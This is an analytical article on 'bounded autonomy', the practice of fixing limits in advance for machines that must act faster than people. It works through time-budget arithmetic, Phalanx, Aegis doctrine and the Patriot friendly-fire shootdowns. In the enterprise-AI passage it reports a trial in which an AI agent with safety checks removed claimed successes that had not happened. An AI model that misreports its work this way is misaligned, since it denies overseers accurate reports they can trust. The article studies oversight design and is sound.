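# Bounded autonomy: limiting automated behaviour in advance when response must be fast

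## What bounded autonomy means and why speed calls for it

Bounded autonomy is a design strategy for machines that must react faster than people can. The machine acts without human approval, but only within limits that people set and tested beforehand. Each limit, or bound, restricts where, when or on what the machine may act, or which actions it may take. Engineers have built such systems to defend warships against missiles and to pull fighter aircraft out of dives, and security teams use the same approach against intrusions into computer networks. The people responsible lose the chance to judge the event while it happens, but they gain speed and behaviour they can predict fairly well because they chose its limits.

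*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI models that write, protect and attack software, describes bounded autonomy as moving the human decision to before the event when nobody could respond soon enough. Speed is only one of Ghanem's criteria for how much autonomy to allow. The others include the consequence of an action, whether anyone can reverse or verify it, and how exposed it is to an adversary. Reversibility matters a good deal in practice, because an administrator can reconnect a laptop that a security program cut off by mistake, but nobody can undo a missile hit.

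### Two other uses of the phrase

Schraagen (2024) argues in *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of a book on military AI, that all current machine autonomy is bounded. He models the idea on Herbert Simon's bounded rationality. Simon argued that the problems people face are far too large for the human mind, so people build a simplified picture of the situation and behave rationally with respect to that picture. Schraagen thinks the same holds for machines. Drawing on a 2018 framework by Kaber, he says a fully autonomous system would have to keep itself going in its surroundings, work without help and set its own goals. No current system does all three outside known and static environments.

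That is a claim about competence. A car that drives well in Arizona sunshine but fails in snow has bounded autonomy in Schraagen's sense, even if nobody set that limit. In the design sense, a bound limits what the car is permitted to do. Somebody decided that it may not drive itself in snow and built in something that stops it. A sensible designer permits the car to drive itself only in conditions well within its competence. Engineers call the conditions for which they designed and tested a system its operational design domain, and no test evidence supports a bound wider than that domain.

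Writers on business software use the phrase more loosely. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI Knows Its Limits*, a trade article, recommends giving AI agents "narrow mandates inside explicit operating rules". *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) is more exact. It describes a design in which a language model may interpret a request and propose an action but never touches the company's records directly. Software first checks the user's permissions and the details of the request, and a person may have to confirm sensitive steps. In *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (2026), a program works through a software team's outstanding jobs under rate limits and resource caps. It has about 120 prepared repair plans, each with preconditions, checks and a way to hand the problem to a person.

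That last arrangement is close to the strict sense and differs mainly in motive. Designers put bounds on office agents because they do not trust the model, and there is usually time to stop and ask. The strict sense applies when there is no time to ask.

### Automatic machines, autonomous machines and the person's place

Most of the machines in question are simpler than the word "autonomy" suggests. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones. An autonomous system takes a high-level goal from its operators, perceives its surroundings and picks one course of action from several. People may be able to predict its overall activity but not each action. An automated system also needs little human involvement, but it performs only pre-programmed actions. The ministry treats the range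 from manual to fully autonomous operation as a continuum.

In its *Body of Knowledge definitions*, the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy makes the same point with a kettle that shuts off when the water boils, which it calls automatic. The centre would expect to speak of autonomy where the environment is open, as on a public road, where there are very many options, and where there is real uncertainty about the situation or what to do.

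By those standards many fast defensive systems are automatic. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that air-defence systems that can be autonomous weapons generally run on simple, rule-based software rather than AI. They can still count as autonomous under the American military definition, which Schraagen discusses, because it requires only that a weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. "Autonomy" in "bounded autonomy" likewise means only that a system can act without further intervention, whatever software it runs on.

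Another set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. Schraagen's main example of this is the Harpy, a munition that flies a search pattern over an area and dives into any radar that meets its criteria.

All of these terms describe autonomy from the moment of activation, which Schraagen thinks is too late. Schraagen therefore distinguishes mission autonomy from platform autonomy. Mission autonomy covers what a system should do and under which constraints. It belongs to people, including the commander who orders the task and the planners, designers and testers, sometimes hundreds of them, who work earlier. Platform autonomy covers what the machine then does by itself within those constraints, such as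 selecting and engaging a target. The label "mission autonomy" is awkward because it names something the machine does not have, but the distinction shows where the human decision is made. Before a Harpy flies, somebody has decided which radars it may attack and in what area. A guided missile aimed at a single target leaves less open, but Schraagen sees this as only a difference of degree. Whether a decision made so early amounts to human control is disputed.

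### The time budget

Whether a person can approve each action is partly a question of arithmetic. The time budget is the time between detecting a danger and the last moment at which a response still works. A person can stay in the loop only if

*detection + understanding + decision + execution < time budget*

where detection means that the person notices the alarm, and execution that the person carries out the response.

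The time an operator has to respond is shorter than the time until harm arrives. In a made-up case, a danger first appears 20 seconds before impact. The sensors need 3 seconds to confirm it and raise an alarm, and the remedy needs 5 seconds to take effect, which leaves the operator 12. An operator who takes 3 seconds to notice the alarm, 6 to understand it, 3 to decide and 1 to press the button acts 1 second too late.

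*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) is a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). It defines the time available for an operator to respond to a fault as the period from the plant's signal that it needs a safety system to the last moment when that system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state. For faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, ONR expects safety systems to start automatically. If the company running the plant wants to rely on a human action instead, the action ordinarily counts only from 30 minutes after the signal, or later if diagnosis takes longer, and the person must finish it before that last moment.

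ONR bases the 30 minutes on the premise that people are most likely to err right after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and face many alarms at once. It acknowledges that the figure does not come from a study of how long operators need. Exceptions are possible. A crane driver, for example, might get credit for reacting sooner, because the driver is already at the controls, few things can go wrong and the right answer is always to stop. GlobalSpec's summary of *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) describes a similar American standard, which uses response times to separate the actions an operator may take from those that must be automatic. The British principles are under revision, with ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) out for consultation.

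An operator must be able to respond in time reliably. In its criteria for what plant staff do by hand during a fire, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes reliable actions from feasible ones. A crew shows that an action is feasible by completing it in time during a demonstration. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. Demonstrations cannot easily reproduce smoke, noise or fear, and crews differ, so the NRC wants enough spare time for someone to make a slip and recover from it. The made-up operator above missed by a second, and responding two seconds faster would have left only one second to spare, which is too little to recover from a slip.

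A veto takes time as well. A person on the loop has to notice what the machine is about to do, see that it is wrong and cancel it before it takes effect. If there is no time to approve an action, there is seldom time to veto it, and the person can at most switch the system off before the next one. ONR goes further and withholds the veto for the first half hour. Operators may start a safety system early, but the design should not let them disable one that is responding correctly to a live demand.

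When the total time is too long, people can act earlier by detecting the danger sooner or by responding before they are sure of it, which causes more false alarms. A designer can sometimes get the same effect by making the early phase of the danger survivable. ONR gives the example of a cooling system with enough water that nobody has to start anything by hand early in a fault.

People can also accept the loss. This may well be the right choice when a failure is rare or does little damage, and they can buy insurance against it.

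People can instead decide in advance how the machine will respond. Then only the machine's detection and execution have to fit into the time available. People still have to understand the situation, but they do so months earlier, for a whole class of events, and in terms a machine can check, such as speed, angle of approach and height above the ground. Anything those terms leave out cannot affect the response. Schraagen notes that automatic guns on warships treat a friendly target that matches the criteria the same way as a hostile one.

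### Bounds and their price

JSP 936 requires measures that constrain a system's behaviour, and the constraints it lists are geospatial, temporal and functional. A geospatial bound limits where a machine may act. A robot lawnmower, for example, turns back at a wire buried around the lawn. A temporal bound limits when the machine may act, as with a burglar alarm set to work only from midnight to six. A functional bound limits what the machine may do, or what it may act on. A bank's fraud filter may block a card payment immediately, but it cannot move money or close the account. Real systems often combine these bounds. The same filter might block only foreign payments above a certain sum, and only during the first day after the holder reports the card missing.

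Bounds also appeal to whoever has to vouch for the machine. The lawnmower's owner does not need to know how well it can tell grass from tulips, as long as the tulips are outside the wire. The ministry gives much the same reason, which is that bounds make the risks easier to quantify.

A machine of this kind can make two kinds of error. An unneeded intervention is an automatic action with no danger to justify it, which pilots call a nuisance activation. A missed intervention is a failure to act when action was needed, including in cases the bounds deliberately excluded.

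Unneeded interventions can themselves do harm. Schraagen mentions self-driving cars that cause rear-end collisions by braking hard for pigeons, whose behaviour a human driver would anticipate. Unneeded interventions can also easily outnumber useful ones, because real dangers are rare. If a system meets one real danger in 10,000 hours of use and acts needlessly once every 1,000 hours, its users will see ten needless actions for each useful one, and some will switch it off.

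Tighter bounds reduce these errors, and surprises in general, because the machine has fewer occasions to act and testers can cover more of them. They also lead to more missed interventions. Suppose engineers let a car's emergency brake act only below 50 kilometres per hour. At motorway speed, the brake will never activate for a pigeon, but it will also never stop the car short of a stationary lorry. Better detection software would not help, because the bound applies however certain the detection is. How tight the bound should be depends on how often each kind of error occurs and how much harm it does. A needless reactor shutdown costs money, while a needless missile launch can kill an aircrew, so an error rate that is a nuisance for the reactor may be intolerable for the missile.

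In one experiment, bounds did not seem to reduce performance. Sohail and Haider ran 25 trials in a working business application. With all its checks in place, their AI system completed 23 tasks and did nothing unsafe. With safety layers switched off, it completed 17. The checks returned specific error messages, which the model used to correct its requests, while the less restricted version retried on generic errors or reported successes that had not happened. This is a small test by the system's own designers, but the explanation is plausible. The benefit also depends on having time to try again. An office agent can correct a blocked request and resubmit it, and the two tasks left unfinished under full checks did no damage in the meantime. A ship's gun that holds fire because an incoming missile falls outside its preset limits may not get another chance.

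## Ship defences that fire within preset limits

In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying anti-ship missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on automation in air defence, describes how the loss increased navies' fear that they could no longer react fast enough. The United States then developed Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find an incoming missile and shoot at it on its own, and the Netherlands developed a similar gun called Goalkeeper. By 2017 American industry had built more than 850 Phalanx guns for over twenty countries. Both guns are a last resort against threats that a ship has failed to stop further out with missiles or jamming.

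### How the guns choose a target

A Phalanx or Goalkeeper does nothing until a sailor activates it. In automatic mode, its search radar then sweeps for moving objects. When the radar finds one, the system measures its position repeatedly to work out its speed and heading. The computer compares the results with preset criteria. Schraagen's examples are angle of approach and speed, for which operators set a minimum and maximum. Such criteria exclude a gull, which is too slow, and an airliner passing to one side, which is not heading for the ship. If the object meets all the criteria and comes within range, the gun fires. The Phalanx radar follows the bullets as well as the target, so the system can correct its aim during the burst. It then checks whether anything still meets the criteria, and either fires again or goes back to searching.

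Operators can watch the gun and switch it off, but seldom in time to stop it from hitting the wrong target. Phalanx is effective out to about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. *Meaning-less Human Control* describes the operator's power as a "time-restricted veto". To use it well, the operator has to know the gun's criteria and follow events, and the report finds that operators cannot always do either.

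People therefore control the gun mainly through its settings and the decision to switch it to automatic. The report quotes a 2014 answer to the British Parliament in which the government said that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. That could mean approving each target or just switching the gun to automatic.

A weapon's ammunition also limits the damage it can do. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, measures the danger of a failing weapon by the damage it can do before a person corrects it. In Scharre's extreme case, the weapon keeps engaging the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. A Phalanx would empty its magazine after roughly 20 seconds of continuous fire. A ship's long-range missiles could do far more harm in such a failure, and the US Navy gives the crews who operate them many more ways to limit what the automation does.

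### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, links a ship's radar, computers and weapons. The U.S. Navy fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as one system "from detection to kill". The radar can track more than 100 targets at once. A computer called Command and Decision determines how the system responds to them, and the crew controls that computer partly through if-then rules called "doctrine statements".

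Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a US Naval War College paper, lists what the rules can test:

- where the object is, by range, bearing and altitude;
- how it moves, including its course, its speed and how close it will pass to the ship;
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water;
- what identity the system has assigned to it, and how it answers an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply with a code.

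Under a hypothetical rule, the system would engage any airborne object that is within 20 kilometres, below 50 metres, heading for the ship at more than 250 metres per second and not identifying itself as friendly.

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four modes, which determine how much the computer does when a rule applies. In manual mode, people carry out the engagement themselves. In Semi-Auto, the computer helps work out how to hit the target, but a person makes the final decision. Auto SM automates more of the process, but a person must still act before anything fires. Aegis fires by itself only in Auto-Special, where it engages whatever meets the rule's conditions and a person on the loop can stop it. A crew can run different modes at once, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

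The crew starts writing its doctrine months before a deployment. A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors considers the mission and the likely threats in the region, then recommends rules to the captain, who approves them. Some rules are for ordinary conditions, when there is time to examine each contact, and others are for saturation, when too many missiles arrive for people to keep up. Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS *Ramage* whom Scharre interviewed, grouped the saturation rules so that one button would activate them all.

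When the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew runs the rules against the real traffic there to see whether anything harmless would trigger them. The Fire Inhibit Switch, a key that physically cuts the power needed to launch, makes this safe. Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, or delegate that authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the watch in the combat information centre. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready.

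In a simulator, Galluch's team showed Scharre how the modes differ. A manual launch took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missile launched within a few seconds. Even then, the key stayed at red (off) until the simulated threat appeared and Galluch ordered the officer to turn it. The officer turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. After another automatic launch, the team destroyed that missile in flight on Galluch's order.

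The crew had therefore used the key to put a person back in the loop, even though the software was in its most automatic mode. Montgomery describes this deliberate human break before firing as normal Navy practice. The operators Montgomery interviewed gave two reasons for it. They thought the decision to kill belonged to the captain, and they did not trust Aegis enough to let it fire alone. Part of the distrust came from the radar, which can show objects that do not exist or miss ones that do, especially near a coast or in turbulent air. The rest came from not knowing how the doctrine statements would interact. Such interactions are a serious problem when bounds are meant to make a machine predictable. A sailor can easily understand one if-then rule, but two dozen overlapping rules are harder to understand, and crews have to test the combination as well as each rule.

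### The time budget for a sea-skimming missile

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the waves, because the curve of the earth then hides them from the ship's radar for most of the journey. The distance at which the radar can first see one, in kilometres, is approximately

*4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)*

with both heights in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar beams in the atmosphere. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the result is 27.6 kilometres. The missile covers that in 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, which is just below the speed of sound. At 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, it needs 41 seconds, and at 1,700, about five times the speed of sound, it needs 16.

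The crew cannot use all of this time. Suppose the radar sees the missile the moment it clears the horizon and needs 5 seconds to establish a track. Suppose the ship's interceptor missile averages 600 metres per second and must hit its target at least 2 kilometres away to keep wreckage from striking the ship. The interceptor then needs a little over 3 seconds to cover that distance. A cautious captain would also want time for a second attempt, which means trying to hit the missile further out the first time, taking perhaps 3 seconds to see whether the shot worked, and launching again if it didn't. These round numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real interceptor.

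| Missile speed | From horizon to ship | Left for people, one attempt | Left for people, second attempt in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 77 s | 68 s |
| 680 m/s | 41 s | 29 s | 16 s |
| 1,700 m/s | 16 s | 7 s | none |

*Army of None* gives launch times that can be compared with these figures. If the manual launch took 40 seconds, Semi-Auto took less than 20. The crew could fire manually at the slowest missile with time to spare, but manual firing would be too slow against the middle one. Semi-Auto would allow one attempt at the middle missile, with little chance of a second. Only Auto-Special would be quick enough against the fastest, and somebody would have to turn the key beforehand or within a few seconds. A real crew would probably do worse, because Galluch's sailors knew a target was coming.

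Manual control is also harder against several missiles at once. If four of the slow missiles cleared the horizon together, a crew firing manually every 40 seconds would launch one interceptor in time and the next 3 seconds too late. Galluch thought manual control worked well against one or two threats, but the watch is only ten or twelve people, who may also be controlling fighters and fighting off patrol boats.

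The bottom row is an extreme case, since it assumes that a missile can fly at five times the speed of sound just above the sea. At an altitude of 20 kilometres, the same missile would rise above the radar horizon about 600 kilometres away and take almost six minutes to arrive. Speed alone does not rule out a human decision, but a ship has the least time to respond when a fast missile is also detected late.

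Montgomery thinks the Navy's practice of waiting for a human decision before firing has become dangerous. The paper opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. Its captain has set Aegis to require an operator's permission and left the key off, as is usual in peacetime, and the crew gets less than five seconds' warning of missiles flying at three times the speed of sound. Montgomery concludes that policy makers assume there is time for judgement when often there is not. But Montgomery also points out that an accidental launch in those waters could look to China like an attack. A captain there has reason to fear firing unnecessarily as well as failing to fire, and knowing how little time there is to respond does not show which to fear more.

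Another remedy is to help people understand the situation faster while leaving the decision to them. Kelly, in *The Royal Navy Has Been Pitting AI Software Against Supersonic Missiles*, reports a trial off Scotland in which the destroyer HMS *Dragon* used two AI programs against a live supersonic missile threat. Startle gave sailors live alerts and recommendations, and Sycoiea identified threats and matched weapons to them. But people may simply accept the advice. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, warn that operators tend to trust automated results and disregard contradictory information. They would have a person actively consent to each step unless almost no time is left.

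### Accidents inside the rules

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired anti-ship missiles at the American battleship USS *Missouri*. The battleship launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and locked on to the chaff. Four of its rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody was hurt. A British destroyer, HMS *Gloucester*, shot down the missile that threatened the battleship.

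The *Jarrett*'s gun fired at the chaff without an order from the crew, but within its preset limits, which took no account of what lay behind the target. Criteria such as speed and angle of approach restrict what the gun shoots at, but bullets that miss keep going, and ships in a formation are often close together. The crew could have prevented the accident by setting a no-fire sector, but that would have left a gap in the *Jarrett*'s defences on the side where the *Missouri* was.

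In the other well-known case, during a Pacific exercise in June 1996, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* when the ship's Phalanx gun shot the aircraft down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer on the *Yugiri* had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was clear of the area it could engage.

In this case a person authorised the firing, but the gun selected what to fire at. An aircraft and the target it tows have the same speed and heading, so a gun that does not test for friend or foe cannot distinguish them. The safe procedure was to wait until only the towed target was within range. Nothing in the gun enforced that limit, so it depended on someone getting the timing right.

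### Mistakes with people deciding

Far worse errors have happened even with human approval. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The airliner's normal route led towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and it did not answer their radio warnings. The captain ordered a missile launch, and all 290 people aboard the airliner died.

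The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported it descending towards them. The airliner was also sending a civilian IFF signal. *Army of None* argues that more automation might have helped, because under well-written doctrine the system should not have fired at an aircraft on a commercial route with that signal, and a computer would not have lost track of it in the confusion of a gun battle.

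That seems right but incomplete, because a doctrine statement limits only what Aegis does by itself. The captain could still have fired manually, and a crew convinced that a fighter was attacking might well have done so. Preset rules would have prevented the disaster only if the crew had treated the computer's failure to fire as a reason to doubt their own judgement.

In 2018 *Army of None* reported that nothing similar had happened with Aegis in nearly thirty years. It credited crews who wrote their own rules and supervised the system closely. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked for the US Army on the Patriot air-defence system, thought daily use at sea also helped, because Aegis crews learned how good they really were.

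In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea. The jet was returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* after a night of strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had identified the jet as a Houthi cruise missile. The jet's two aviators ejected just before the cruiser's missile hit. About a minute later, the *Gettysburg* fired at a second F/A-18 and missed by one or two aircraft lengths. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the cruiser targeted a third jet but didn't fire.

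In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), its summary of the investigation released that December, U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group. If Hawley was right about daily practice, that was a bad sign, because the crew could have used Aegis every day without practising the coordination it needed that night.

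The equipment was failing as well. IFF worked only intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been dropping out. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it shortly before firing. The investigators still held the captain responsible. They found the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available.

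None of the published accounts identifies the mode Aegis was in, but the investigators treated both launches as the captain's decision. People had a chance to stop the second launch but did not. A voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", yet Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

Preset rules probably would not have saved these aircraft. Aegis doctrine tests a contact's identity and its IFF reply, and that night both were wrong or missing. A rule about speed or height might have excluded the jets if aircraft coming in to land looked different enough from a cruise missile. Otherwise, an automatic mode would have made the same mistake sooner. The *Vincennes* crew misread accurate information that a rule could have used correctly, but much of the information on the *Gettysburg* was bad.

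### What the Red Sea fighting shows about automatic modes

The Houthi campaign, which began in late 2023, gave these defences their longest test in combat. A chart in the *Gettysburg* investigation lists more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy assets after October 2023, and over 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting. Most interceptions used missiles and took place well away from the ship. But on 30 January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx shot it down.

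The Navy has not made public whether the gun was in automatic mode. It probably was, because a missile at 300 metres per second covers a mile in about five seconds, which seems too short for a sailor to examine the target and approve the shot. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI in war, includes both Phalanx and Aegis among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot, but this does not show how crews used them in the Red Sea. The success on the *Gravely* is therefore good evidence that the gun can stop such a missile, but it is weaker evidence about automatic firing and does not establish a success rate.

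A Navy officer told reporters that the fighting had exposed several faults in the Aegis software, including an IFF problem that affected other ships besides the *Gettysburg*. The Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults in the year after the shootdown. If a preset rule relies on IFF, a crew can test it thoroughly in port and still find at sea that the IFF signal is wrong.

Crews also manoeuvred to evade missiles. In April 2025 the carrier *Truman* had Aegis escorts but still turned hard to evade an incoming ballistic missile in case it got through. A fighter and the tractor moving it fell overboard from the hangar. U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributed the loss mainly to a failure of the aircraft's brakes.

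### What narrow criteria cost

The main drawback of the guns' narrow limits is their short range, which leaves little time to fire. A Phalanx has five seconds to stop a missile travelling just below the speed of sound, about two seconds at 680 metres per second, and less than one at 1,700. If the first burst fails, there may be no time for another, and even a good hit can leave burning wreckage flying towards the ship. A longer-ranged gun would have more time, but it would also put more aircraft and ships at risk.

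Narrow criteria also exclude some real threats. If the crew sets a minimum speed high enough to rule out helicopters, the gun won't fire on many attack drones either. If they lower it, the gun may fire on friendly helicopters. Slow drones give people more time to respond. One flying at 50 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover 5 kilometres, long enough for a sailor to look at it and decide whether to fire. It therefore makes sense to reserve automatic fire for fast missiles and leave slow targets to people, though a large swarm of drones could still overwhelm the crew.

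An enemy who learns the criteria can exploit them. It could fly below the minimum speed, or send cheap decoys that meet every criterion to use up the gun's 20 seconds of ammunition. Scharre warns that automated systems can fail badly outside the conditions they were programmed for, and lists manipulation by an enemy among the causes. Aegis crews can make exploitation harder by changing their doctrine between regions, which they should do anyway because the threats differ, but the guns have fewer settings to change.

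The most consequential limit may be the decision about when to switch the system on. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx in standby, and it never fired.

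## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot is a land-based system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles, and its crews were operating under a limit that should have protected both jets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. A battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. The limit failed because it depended on the battery's computer to classify targets correctly, and in each case the computer reported a missile when only a friendly jet was there.

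### How a battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for the crew. Like a Phalanx, it checks each radar track against preset criteria, with a separate set for each type of threat. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown, says the criteria for hostile missiles include the flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. If a track meets the criteria, the crew's screen shows the symbol for that threat.

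An IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the right code to send one. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that an object is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not reply either.

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the crew's next step depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

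Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. Engineers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly that high, and people would have tolerated a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and its tracks are more ambiguous.

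When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews had to stop Scud ballistic missiles, which left too little time for a person to work through each engagement, so they switched to automatic. The Army was so pleased with the results that it began to rely on that mode. Hawley, who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, argued against this in 1992 and "got nowhere".

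### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado, the second aircraft of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was flying at the published speed and height for returning aircraft. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members instantly.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, apparently coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Ministry of Defence accepts that they followed their self-defence rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the American investigation found no negligence and called the shot "perceived self-defense".

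The British inquiry traced the mistake largely to the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. These were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might have missed a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had, but the broad ones matched aircraft landing normally nearby.

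A working IFF reply would still have prevented the classification. The Tornado's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, had passed a ground crew check before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not show in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the aircrew could use them only if they knew it had failed.

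The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. But if the power failure had disabled every mode, the missing codes would have made no difference.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have identified the track as a friendly aircraft. The people who planned the return route had not taken the Patriots' positions into account.

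Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the track as the flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's weapons or to spotting false alarms. And if the track had been a missile, as the symbol indicated, every second of delay would have brought it closer to the crew's radar.

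The system therefore worked as programmed: it tracked a real object, applied the criteria and displayed the result. People had written the criteria and the rules of engagement, and had sent the battery to war without its communications. What the crew did in the last minute is less clear. The ministry writes that they launched the missile but does not name the operating mode, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The crew had that minute to approve the shot if the system was in semi-automatic mode, or to cancel it if the system was in automatic. In either mode, they had little besides the computer's symbol on which to base the decision.

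### The F/A-18

A Patriot missile shot down Navy Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala on 2 April, as he returned from a mission. In his last e-mail home, White had written that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003).

According to Hawley, commanders had by then ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, a safeguard added after the loss of the Tornado. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until somebody returned it to ready. The delay was meant to give people a second look at each target.

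On 2 April, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer controlling the engagement from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

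In this case the machine produced the false track and launched the missile. People had left the batteries in automatic mode and given the order that removed the last barrier to firing, and nobody aborted the missile in flight. That barrier, like the key on an Aegis ship, is a safeguard only if whoever removes it understands that the system may then fire at once.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). It released its findings more than 20 months after White's death.

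### Why a small error rate was not small enough

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of fighting, and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. It rounds the ratio of sorties to missiles to 4,000 to 1, although the exact figure is closer to 4,600 to 1. Patriot engaged all nine, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

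With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier will make mistakes. Suppose that on one sortie in 10,000, some battery wrongly marks the aircraft as a threat. The expected number of friendly aircraft marked is then

*41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1*

If the system also detects all nine real missiles, there will be about 13 alarms, and nearly a third of them will be for friendly aircraft. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates and for a hypothetical war with the same air traffic but 900 enemy missiles.

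| Friendly sorties wrongly marked | Friendly aircraft marked | Share of alarms that are friendly, 9 missiles | Share of alarms that are friendly, 900 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.05% |

In the war with 900 missiles, a crew that trusts every alarm will nearly always be right and will have little time to check. The board says that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited such heavy attacks. But the number of friendly aircraft wrongly marked is the same in both wars, because it depends only on the air traffic and the error rate.

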